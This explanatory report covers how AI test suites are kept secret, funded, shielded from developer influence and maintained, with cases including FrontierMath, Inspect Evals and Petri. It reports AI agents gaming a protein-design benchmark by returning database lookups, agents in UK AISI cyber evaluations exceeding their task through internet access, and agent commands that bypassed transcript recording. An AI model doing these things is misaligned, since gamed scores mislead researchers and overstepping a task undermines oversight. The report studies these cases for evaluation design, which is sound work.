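### Test questions that have to stay secret

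Suppose a model has seen some of a test's questions and answers during training. Let *p* be the share of questions the model can really answer, and *c* the share it has memorized. Its score is

*s = c + (1 − c)p*.

A model that can answer 60 percent of the questions and has memorized none scores 60 percent. A weaker model that has memorized the answers to 40 percent and can answer only half of the rest scores 70 percent, so the test ranks the weaker model higher.

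The steward (the organization that maintains a shared product after its release) can look for memorization by publishing half the questions and keeping the other half secret. If the halves are equally hard, the weaker model scores 70 percent on the public half and about 50 percent on the secret one. Smaller amounts of memorization are harder to detect because chance alone can easily produce a gap of eight or nine points with 250 questions in each half, or about four points with 1,000.

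To test a commercial model on secret questions, the steward usually has to send them to the developer's computers, so it needs the developer to agree not to keep them. A funder may also want to see the questions, which led to the dispute over FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for.

Outsiders can still verify a good deal. The steward can publish the scoring code and a few sample questions, and let an independent group read the rest under a confidentiality agreement and rerun some of the tests. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. When the steward retires and releases the questions, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that they are the originals. The file should include random characters so that nobody can use the hash to confirm a guess about its contents. A matching hash doesn't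 show that the questions were good or that nobody leaked them.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why secret questions aren't enough. In the experiment, AI agents had to rebuild selected functions of three biological AI tools from either the abstract or the full text of a paper. Each agent had the training data and 12 hours on one processor, without internet access. A separate computer, which the agent couldn't reach, held the test data and scored the finished tool.

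On the most complex tool, which designs proteins, programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked up known protein structures and returned them instead of designing proteins. They still scored between 90 and 105 percent as high as the original tool. The researchers discovered the problem only when they examined the outputs, 86 to 98 percent of which were near-identical to entries in a public database. A steward that keeps the questions secret should therefore let outsiders see as many of the answers as it can without revealing the questions.

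Muthupandiyan and colleagues also looked for memorization, since two of the three tools have public code that the agents' models may have seen in training. They had a model search the agents' transcripts for signs of prior knowledge, and compared the agents' code with the originals. They found moderate evidence of memorization but couldn't tell how much it had helped the agents. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the third tool because the paper doesn't name it, for commercial reasons.

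### How access affected research in biology

The best evidence on the harm from restricting access comes from biology, where economists have found cases in which access changed for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the research.

*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) studies the race to sequence the human genome. The public Human Genome Project required laboratories to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, finished a draft in 2001 and restricted use of the genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could use Celera's data for noncommercial research, but companies needed a license for any product based on them. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although everyone knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003.

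Celera's restrictions covered 1,682 of 27,882 genes. By 2009, those genes averaged 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Three percent were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the other genes. Part of the gap arose because the public project had targeted medically important genes early, leaving less promising ones to Celera.

To deal with this, Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001 and followed the same genes before and after they became public. Williams also compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project re-sequenced in 2002 with 635 that it re-sequenced in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene fell into, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development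 by 20 to 30 percent. Researchers soon published about as much each year on the genes released in 2003 as on those released in 2002, but through 2009 the later group remained less likely to have a known link to a human trait.

Celera may have caused the whole genome to be sequenced sooner, because the public project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 after the company entered the race. The study therefore doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Williams suggests that a one-time payment for releasing the data might have kept that benefit without the restrictions. Similarly, a donor could pay the startup in the earlier example $400,000 to release its dataset immediately instead of selling an AI developer six months of exclusive use.

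In a second case, DuPont controlled patents on two methods of making genetically engineered mice, Cre-lox and Onco, and required academics to get costly licenses and report on their progress every year. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to relax these terms. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), researchers then needed only a one-page form and a small fee.

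*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) linked 2,171 mice to the papers that first described them and counted later citations. It compared 130 Cre-lox and Onco mice, whose access terms had been eased, with 2,041 mice whose terms had not changed. Easier access raised annual citations by about 30 percent, and the effect grew from 22 percent in the early years to 43 percent later. A stricter test in Aghion's lecture slides, *Économie de la science* (2016), allows the two groups to have different trends. In that test, the immediate jump falls to about 15 percent, with faster growth afterward.

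Most of the new work came from newcomers. Citations by senior scientists who had never cited a given mouse rose by 38 percent. Citations by those who had rose by 13 percent, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. In the published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also report that easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice, though it might have if patents were the main reason to make them.

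Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied what happens when a public collection takes over research materials such as cell lines. They followed 108 papers whose materials moved from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection, and 108 similar papers whose materials did not move. *How research goes viral*, from MIT News, reports that citations rose by 57 to 135 percent after the move. The gain was 116 percent for papers in lesser-known journals and 70 percent for those in leading ones.

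*A Penny for your Quotes?* (Furman and Stern, 2007), an early version of the study, found no rise in citations before the materials moved, which makes it less likely that the collection had picked papers that were already becoming popular. Depositing one material cost about $10,000 and brought 8 to 37 extra citations, or roughly $270 to $1,240 per citation, compared with at least $2,400 for ordinary university research. But the collection also checks that its materials are correctly labeled. Many laboratories had unknowingly worked with cells contaminated by a single fast-growing line, so some of the gain probably came from reliability rather than access.

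A later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications for genes and found instead that patents had, on average, no important effect on later innovation. Legal ownership alone may therefore do little harm. The owner's prices and the amount of paperwork it requires could matter more.

### What carries over to AI tools

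The findings about newcomers are probably the most useful for alignment research. A steward who admits only people with a strong publication record will mostly help those who could have managed anyway. Checking what applicants plan to do and whether they can keep the material safe would be better. Access doesn't have to be unconditional to be valuable, since researchers who used the mice still had to fill in a form.

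The percentages may not apply to AI test suites. Restrictions might do less harm, because a researcher who can't get a test suite can sometimes write another with the help of agents, and replacing a mouse was much harder. But delays might do more harm. A year's delay did lasting damage to research on genes even though genes don't go out of date, and most AI test suites would be worthless after the same delay.

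None of these studies measured misuse. They counted a citation as a benefit whatever the research led to, even though some of the biological materials could do harm. The dual-use problem is more direct in AI because the same file that helps alignment researchers may also help people attack a system or build a more capable one. As a rough calculation, a restriction that cost a quarter of the earlier tool's $1 million in benefits would have to prevent at least $250,000 of expected harm to be justified. Halving a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $1 billion disaster would be just enough. A restriction on an ordinary tool would rarely prevent that much harm.

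AI agents have also made some restrictions less effective. In the experiment by Muthupandiyan and colleagues, all four models rebuilt the chosen function of a closed-source tool for designing molecules. Even with only the abstract of the tool's paper, they came within 2 percent of its score on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also matched the score of ProteinMPNN, a well-known tool for designing protein sequences, from the abstract alone, and beat it by almost 10 percent with the full paper. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool.

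These scores cover one measure for each tool, and the agents could concentrate on it, so the copies weren't necessarily better overall. On the hardest tool, the best attempt other than the lookup programs reached 60 percent of the original's score, and its proteins lacked a structure that nearly all of the original's contained. Most importantly, the agents received the training data. An owner who publishes a method and its data but withholds the code therefore probably gains very little protection. Withholding data may work better, and an agent can't reconstruct a secret set of test questions from a paper that only describes it.

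Owners of open models can also remove dangerous material from the data before training. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found this effective and selective in protein models, but people might still undo it by training the model further. Safeguards that developers add after the main training often take little computing to remove. Filtering usually takes more to reverse, so it makes open release safer, though some risk remains.

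### What each form tends to release

Nonprofit institutes have the most reason to publish, because donors usually want wide use and there are no investors to object. The main exception is work on unreleased models, where the model developer sets the terms. A donor can write the license and release date into its agreement with a nonprofit, as it can with a startup.

A government laboratory may publish some of its products and classify others. UK AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that saves money by ending a test once its results are precise enough, and there is little reason to restrict a tool like that. But UK AISI has also pointed out that state evaluators have the advantage of being able to use national security expertise and information in their tests. A test that contains such information can't be public. Before placing a product in a government laboratory, a founder should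 identify which parts will depend on secrets and keep them separate from the rest.

An FRO's planned end date favors open release, because no one has to approve users after the organization closes. If an FRO builds a restricted dataset, it must find a successor willing to review applications for as long as people want the data, and that successor may be stricter or more careless than the original team.

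Startups such as Arena keep much of their most valuable data for paying customers, so a funder who pays a startup to build something should specify that researchers will get the same version as paying customers.

### Paying for security

Openly released files don't need to be kept secret, but users still need to know that nobody has tampered with them. An attacker who breaks into a popular host could add a hidden fault to a dataset or software, and thousands of people might download it before anyone noticed. This is a practical worry because in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts much open research material. Publishing each file's hash on a separate site would let users check their copies. The steward also needs the contact list that Princeton CITP recommends, so it can warn users.

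One break-in at a shared service could expose every user's unpublished experiments as well as the model. Two full-time security engineers at $250,000 each would add $500,000 to the $1.2 million annual cost of the hosted service in the earlier example. With 40 users, the cost per user would rise from $30,000 to $42,500. Sharing still saves money, because 40 separate services would each need their own protection, but a funder who leaves security out of the budget will underestimate the cost by almost a third.

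Even a well-funded host can get this wrong, as UK AISI found. In its cyber tests, some agents went beyond their task using internet access they had been given to match a real attacker's tools. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), before restarting them it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments.

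Several UK AISI teams worked on the changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute had reported the incident in August, and by October 1 it could resume most of its evaluations, though more security work remained. A small nonprofit or startup would have to do the same work without a national cyber agency's help. Unless a test needs the internet, such a group would do better to keep its agents offline.

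## Keeping AI developers from steering the work

A project that needs unreleased models, money or experienced engineers will eventually deal with AI developers, which have plenty of all three. The danger is capture, a shift in what an organization builds, publishes or withholds toward the developers' interests. Capture can happen without bribes or threats, for example when an evaluator that hopes to test a company's next model never proposes a study that would annoy the company.

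| Route | Evidence of capture | Similar but harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The organization drops a project or hides a fact because a developer that pays it wants this | A developer pays for work that the organization had already planned and publishes in full |
| Model access | It delays or softens a bad result to keep its access | It withholds details that would help attackers, and says that it has done so |
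| Staff movement | Staff shape the product to suit a future employer, or take unpublished data with them | They take their skills and published methods to another job |
| Conversion or spinout | Work that donors paid for becomes exclusive to a company | A company pays a fair price and the original product stays free |
| Use of the product to build more capable AI | Developers get early or exclusive use, or their training needs decide what the team builds next | Developers use an open product on the same terms as everyone else |

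In each row, the difference depends on what the organization would have done without the developer, which outsiders can rarely observe. Dated plans help because if a nonprofit published its list of tests before a developer offered it money, anyone can see whether the list changed afterward. An evaluator that tests five developers and takes money from two of them can compare how quickly it published bad results about each. Self-censorship is harder to detect because a study that nobody proposed leaves no record.

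### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. FrontierMath measures capability, not alignment, but Epoch still had to persuade people that the test was fair. It had contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email.

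On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2 percent. The public learned only then that OpenAI had helped pay for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI the same day, but didn't mention that OpenAI could see the problems.

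A month later, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about this. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder or revealing OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have agreed to the deal only if it could be open with the mathematicians.

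Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing as a holdout set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. The contract also allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, without naming it, but Epoch told only some of them.

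Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. According to meemi, who wrote the complaint, Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3.

A developer that promises not to train on a test can still use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose OpenAI tested 100 versions on 250 problems, and each version's true success rate was 25 percent. Each score would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so if the errors were independent, the best version would score about 32 percent by luck. If some versions really were better, the test would help OpenAI find them, and the mathematicians would have helped it build a more capable model. Some mathematicians might have refused to take part for that reason.

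The holdout set offers only partial protection. If a model scored around 25 percent, chance alone could produce a gap of 13 points between the 50 held-out problems and the other 250. The set could therefore be used to detect a model that had memorized most of the answers, but not one that had gained a few points. OpenAI also has the 50 problems, though not the solutions, and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

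Epoch concealed its funder at the funder's request, which fits the definition of capture because its contributors and readers needed to know who the funder was. The evidence that the money affected Epoch's results is much weaker. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and published a score of about 10 percent. The released model was not the version OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had probably used more computing power, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's earlier score was false. But Epoch was evidently willing to publish a result that was unflattering to its sponsor.

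Epoch has since changed its disclosures and its contracts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states beside the results that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the notice, so it also reaches people who never visit Epoch's website.

Epoch's successor benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses questions that mathematicians have not yet solved, so there are no answers to leak. A program called a verifier checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns the new benchmark and that anyone may buy access to the verifiers. OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch in July 2026. Selling to everyone is fairer than a confidential deal with one company, and the income helps pay the mathematicians. But a developer with its own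 copy of a verifier could use it to train models, much as developers use Lean.

OpenAI also remains a customer for the older benchmark. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a FrontierMath data audit among Epoch's work for OpenAI in 2026. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, together 42 percent of the old set. Correcting errors benefits every user, but a sponsor that reports errors only where its own model lost points will raise its own score more than its rivals'. The steward can prevent this by checking every problem, regardless of which models failed it.

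### Mechanize

In April 2025, *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announced a startup that would produce simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". All three founders had worked at Epoch. A simulated workplace lets an AI agent attempt a job repeatedly and learn from its scores, so the same kind of product can test a model or train it. Mechanize's later job advertisement, *Junior Software Engineer*, described the company's customers as "the leading AI labs".

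The announcement upset people who had thought of Epoch as part of the AI safety movement. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes the head of the campaign group PauseAI US calling Besiroglu a traitor. Others asked whether Epoch's research had been helping to make models more capable all along. Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and admits that some of its projects may speed it up. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said he had grown more skeptical of AI risk since starting Epoch, but that his staff held a range of views.

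The strongest evidence of capture would be that the founders had used Epoch's unpublished data or steered its research toward what their company would need. Critics raised the possibility but didn't show that either had happened. The founders had also argued publicly for some time that common fears about AI were exaggerated, so the prospect of profit probably didn't change their minds. One investor, Nat Friedman, had earlier paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, but he invests in many AI projects, so the connection may not have been planned.

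The timing was more awkward because, according to Dyos, Besiroglu and Erdil intended to stay at Epoch for another month or so after the announcement, though Barnett had already left. Even an honest employee would find it hard to ignore the new company's needs when choosing what to work on at Epoch. A nonprofit could move departing staff off benchmark design the day they disclose their plans.

SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported in August that Google was discussing a nonexclusive license to Mechanize's technology and hiring some of its staff. Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported in September that Google had completed the deal and that Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August. The proposed price was about 30 times the total of all the gifts for which Epoch lists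 an amount, and no nonprofit can match that with a retention bonus.

Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, kept funding it. Coefficient had given about $13 million by March 2025, and gave another $26 million in 2026 alone. A donor that wanted reliable public data on AI was still getting it, but one that had hoped to train people for careers in AI safety had more reason to be disappointed, and should have stated that aim in its grant.

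### OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI became an AI developer itself rather than being captured by an outside one. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research. In 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control because, by its own account, donations could not pay for the computing it needed. The company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and any profits above investors' caps would go to the nonprofit.

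The nonprofit's legal control of OpenAI proved weaker than it looked, because the board had the right to replace the chief executive but couldn't replace almost the entire staff. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board.

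In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the company into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees and others objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the conversion that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and initially held about 26 percent of its shares, then worth roughly $130 billion. Investors' returns are no longer capped.

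Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends on how successful the company becomes. In a simplified example, suppose the old caps added up to *K* and the company is worth *V*. Under the caps, the nonprofit would receive *V − K* once *V* exceeded *K*, and nothing before that. With 26 percent of the shares, it has *0.26V*. The caps are better for the nonprofit when

*V > K / 0.74*.

If *K* were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get the same amount under either arrangement at a company value of about $1.35 trillion. At $500 billion, its shares are worth $130 billion, and it would have received nothing under the caps. At $3 trillion, its shares are worth $780 billion, and it would have received $2 trillion under the caps. The nonprofit therefore gave up part of the gains from extreme success, the outcome the caps had been written for.

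OpenAI also changed what it shared over these years. It published the full GPT-2 model in 2019, but offered GPT-3 only through a hosted service in 2020. In 2023 it withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. One would expect a converted nonprofit to worry about competition, but safety could justify the same secrecy in any organization, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. OpenAI released open models again in 2025.

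Software that OpenAI had already released under an open license was unaffected. Gym, its toolkit for training and comparing AI agents, stayed available to everyone, and another nonprofit eventually continued its development. Donors worried about conversion can therefore protect finished tools fairly easily with an open license, but the license doesn't protect what the organization would have built next.

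### Forest Neurotech and Merge Labs

Forest Neurotech, one of Convergent Research's FROs, develops ultrasound devices for imaging and stimulating the brain, not alignment tools. Its leaders, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo, later co-founded the company Merge Labs, and Forest continues as a nonprofit.

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI would join Merge Labs' seed round and work with the company on AI models for science. It lists Altman among the co-founders "in a personal capacity". Press reports cited by TechInformed put the round at about $250 million, which is roughly seven times what a typical FRO spends in five years. OpenAI says it is investing because brain-computer interfaces could give people a more natural way to use AI.

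Merge plans to use ultrasound, as Forest does, along with molecules that connect with neurons. Convergent accepts a company as one possible exit for an FRO, so it may welcome the move. The exit would be bad for Forest's donors if Merge had exclusive rights to Forest's results, or if Forest's remaining projects slowed because its leaders were busy elsewhere. A donor can ask to see the license between the two organizations and compare what Forest releases over the next two years with its earlier plans.

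If the leaders of an FRO for alignment tools started a company with an AI developer's money before the FRO ended, they too would be tempted to save their best improvements for the company.

### Developer money with an outside selector

OpenAI has also paid for alignment research that it doesn't choose. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for UK AISI's Alignment Project. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant. OpenAI says its money doesn't influence selection and only lets the fund support more projects that have already passed expert review.

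If UK AISI ranked all the applications before OpenAI offered any money, the arrangement is good, because the grant would move the cutoff down the list without changing the order. At the fund's average of £450,000 per project, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 more projects. Anyone could confirm that the ranking came first if UK AISI published its date and criteria. A change in the order after the offer would be a reason to worry.

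The next round is more vulnerable to OpenAI's influence. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million, so the selectors know roughly how much money they could lose by choosing a project that embarrasses it. UK AISI also depends on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation for access to unreleased models, though it is still more independent than a committee of OpenAI's staff would be. A multiyear grant paid in advance would reduce the pressure, as would a selector that doesn't test the donor's models.

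### Safeguards and how they fail

Disclosure works best before contributors start, because they can still decline or ask for more money once they learn who is paying, who will own the work and who can see it. In the FrontierMath case, meemi pointed out that many people accept lower pay from a nonprofit than they would from OpenAI. If the mathematicians were paid $500 for each of 300 problems but would have asked OpenAI for $1,000 each, the secrecy cost them $150,000. But a disclosure can be too vague to help, as it would have been here if it had named the funder only as "an AI company". Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and readers may get so used to such notices that they ignore them.

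Caps on any one funder sound sensible but can be very expensive. If one funder may supply at most a fraction *c* of all gifts, and the others give *R*, the most it can give is

*cR / (1 − c)*.

Epoch AI lists $50 million in gifts with stated amounts, of which Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million and other donors about $2.2 million. If Coefficient Giving's share had been capped at one third of the total, it could have given only $1.1 million, and Epoch would have had $3.3 million in total.

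A cap on money from AI developers alone would do less damage, but it could still let one developer fund an entire product. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. A cap of 15 percent of the $13 million that Epoch had received from Coefficient Giving would have allowed about $2 million, enough for OpenAI to pay for the whole benchmark. Outsiders would also struggle to enforce such a cap, because Epoch names the developers it works for but not what each one pays. Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a financial interest in the industry that a limit on grants wouldn't cover. It discloses this and argues that the shares would give it more money when its work matters most.

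The maker of a test should own the data, even if a developer pays for it. Otherwise the developer can decide who else sees the questions, as OpenAI can with its FrontierMath problems. The maker needs an explicit ownership clause in the contract, since Epoch AI describes client ownership as typical for commissioned work. Ownership does little to stop a developer from misusing a copy it already has. A written ban on using the data to train models or choose between them would make a lawsuit easier to win, but someone inside the company would first have to reveal the violation.

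Publication rights let an evaluator release results that a developer would rather keep quiet. A good contract gives the developer perhaps 14 days to point out errors and trade secrets, lets it remove only specified kinds of information, and requires the evaluator to say how much was removed. Even then, as METR found at Anthropic, redactions can remove most of the best evidence. A developer can also comply with the contract and then decline to work with the evaluator again, though agreements that cover several future models make that harder.

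An asset lock is a rule that an organization's property must stay with its charitable purpose if it closes or changes form. US charities already have to follow such rules, and Britain has a type of company with a lock built in. The lock usually permits a sale at a fair price, so it preserves the money more reliably than the work. The OpenAI Foundation ended up with very valuable shares, but owning them doesn't oblige OpenAI to publish its models. An open license protects shared tools better than an asset lock does.

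Spinout rules can require staff to report talks with investors, step back from decisions that affect the new company, and leave unpublished data behind. They can also give every company the same right to license the nonprofit's work. But California, where many of these organizations hire, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A benchmark designer who leaves without any files still knows which tasks are hard for models, and the new employer may want that knowledge.

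### The cost of distance

One serious objection to these precautions is that they would make outside groups less useful. OpenAI argued, when announcing its grant to the Alignment Project, that some alignment research depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing, which independent researchers often lack. A group that refuses every confidentiality agreement may keep full control over its findings but be limited to studying models that are no longer in use. METR would have learned much less about Anthropic if it had refused the company's conditions.

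Developers also know which tests their own researchers would find useful. Epoch says it approached several possible funders before making its deal with OpenAI, and that industry sponsors make a benchmark more influential. Without the deal, there might have been no FrontierMath, or a smaller one that developers ignored. Someone who thinks the public gains more from knowing what AI can do than it loses from faster progress could reasonably accept the deal, provided the mathematicians knew about it.

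But OpenAI itself says that AI companies have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research. Independence from AI companies can even make a tool more relevant, especially if rival developers are supposed to use it. Anthropic recognized this when it handed over Petri.

A developer's money is also much easier to replace than access to its models. Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch was at least 11 times the highest estimate of what FrontierMath cost, but no donor can provide access to a developer's unreleased model. A founder who needs both would do better to raise the money elsewhere and bargain hard with developers only for access. If only a developer will pay, the founder should at least keep ownership of the product, sell the developer's rivals the same access to it, and tell every contributor about the funding before the work starts.

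## Maintaining the product or handing it over

A shared tool needs repairs for as long as people use it, usually long after the money for building it has run out. Its builders can maintain it themselves or hand it over to someone else. The best public account of what maintenance requires comes from Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for UK AISI's evaluation framework, Inspect.

### What upkeep involves

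Some maintenance work comes from changes to software that other people control. A test may depend on dozens of outside programs and datasets, and a new version of any of them can break it. For example, some tests in Inspect Evals stopped working when Hugging Face software moved to version 4.0.0. A new version can also change how a test runs without crashing it, which is harder to notice and may lead researchers to publish wrong scores.

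Bug reports add to the maintainers' work. The UK AI Security Institute's list of fixes to Inspect includes one that stops agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording and another that restores samples that went missing when researchers reopened their logs. Before these fixes, someone looking for deceptive behavior could have missed it because the record was incomplete.

Contributions from outsiders also take up maintainers' time. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their first eight months maintaining Inspect Evals. They organized volunteer engineers into groups of five to ten, each of which worked for five weeks with a project manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed, before writing the test. Volunteers also checked each other's code in pairs. The volunteers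 were unpaid, but someone had to teach them, review their work and maintain the tests after they left.

The maintainers also check that a new test gives results within 5 percent of those its original authors published. Larger differences are fairly common because authors often leave out settings. To save money, contributors often run only part of a test, spending at most $100 or using 10 to 20 percent of the questions. Suppose a model's published score is 60 percent and a contributor runs 100 questions. The standard error is

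*√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049*,

or 4.9 percentage points. If the limit is five points either way, a perfect copy of the test would fail the check about 31 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions it would almost never fail, but the run would cost ten times as much. The maintainers also had to repeat their manual checks whenever a test's code changed.

Tests also become too easy for the best models. Maintainers then have to find harder tests and decide whether the old ones are still worth repairing.

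### Inspect Evals in autumn 2025

Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced the collection as a joint project of UK AISI, the London group Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. In January 2025, UK AISI began paying Arcadia to manage it. By September it had more than 90 tests, and its users included UK AISI, its US counterpart (then called CAISI), METR and the research organization RAND.

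That autumn, Arcadia published a funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable projects. The maintainers had asked UK AISI to pay for 3.0 full-time-equivalent staff instead of 1.5. UK AISI was short of money and its new contract had to include 20 percent value-added tax, so it could afford only 1.2. The maintainers expected £53,000 for September to November and sought another $50,000, which would bring the total to £90,000 and pay for about three staff.

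The maintainers had promised to respond to bug reports and proposed changes within three days. They estimated from past work that meeting this standard more than 80 percent of the time took at least 68 hours of engineering, presumably per week, but they expected to have fewer than 45. They also had no spare time to improve the tests. Six people at UK AISI and two at CAISI had just sent them detailed complaints. Some users didn't trust the tests and ran their own checks first, so several groups were doing the same work.

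Three staff cost £90,000 a quarter, or £360,000 a year (about $468,000 at the $1.30 to the pound assumed earlier). That is £120,000 per person and £4,000 for each of the 90 tests.

The proposal doesn't estimate what the duplicate checks cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a group uses 30 tests, checks each one twice a year and spends two working days on each check. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, the group spends $120,000 a year. Four such groups would spend $480,000, slightly more than three maintainers cost. Careful users would still do some of their own checks even if the tests were well maintained. If better upkeep halved their checking, the savings from about eight such groups would cover the cost of the maintainers. This estimate leaves out users who can't afford any checks and so publish results that contain errors.

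Different groups also pay to run the same tests on the same models. Abbas and colleagues proposed a shared database of trusted results to reduce this waste. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides part of the solution, a common format for recording both the score and how the test was run, so that others can reuse the result.

### Who pays for upkeep

Several of Manifund's "regrantors", people who choose where some of its money goes, supplied the $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested support of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

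By June 2026, Inspect Evals had more than 200 tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The growth may be slightly overstated, because the institute's online list also includes tests from Inspect Harbor, a separate package by Meridian Labs. If 90 tests needed three people, 200 would need six or seven, costing about £800,000 a year. The real need is probably smaller, because AI agents have become much better at routine repairs since autumn 2025. UK AISI did not say in June who was paying the maintainers, and the regrantors' money was meant to last only until November 2025.

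Funders of new work can easily leave out the cost of upkeep because someone else pays it. Coefficient Giving paid to coordinate the volunteers who added tests to Inspect Evals, while UK AISI paid for maintenance. At the 2025 average, ten new tests would add £40,000 a year to the cost of upkeep. Coefficient Giving could report those tests as a result of its funding, while UK AISI could report only that the old ones still work. Much of the benefit of maintenance also goes to organizations that pay nothing towards it, such as METR and RAND.

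Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants, none of them for maintaining old tests. Founders Pledge gave $700,000 to two groups running or developing tests of whether models manipulate people, which were urgent because the EU's AI Office was about to gain enforcement powers. It gave $63,000 for a public dashboard that makes existing test results easier to compare. It also gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a nonprofit that runs coordination groups for other organizations, including two groups whose previous hosts couldn't sustain them. This suggests that donors will pay for continuing work if it is presented as its own project.

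Some people who build on Inspect have had even shorter grants. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, a programmer asks for $10,000 to cover the next month while looking for long-term funding. Meridian Labs had based two of its packages on this programmer's work.

### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

Anthropic handed over its alignment testing tool, Petri, in May 2026. A researcher gives Petri's auditor model a short written scenario, such as one in which the model under test may flatter the plans of a user in a manic episode, and the auditor generates the remaining details. If the model under test resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on every measure and cites the messages that support each score. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current guide, lists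 more than 170 scenarios and 38 measures. Running all the scenarios usually takes a few hours.

Before first releasing Petri in October 2025, Anthropic used it to test 14 models on 111 scenarios. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic cautioned that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, which made comparisons harder. Even with that caveat, rivals have reason to doubt a ranking that puts the test developer's own model first.

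Anthropic handed Petri over to make its results more credible across the industry. It compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, to the Linux Foundation, a large nonprofit that looks after open-source software. The comparison is a little optimistic, because many companies build products on the protocol and so have a commercial reason to pay for its upkeep, while Petri has fewer users of that kind.

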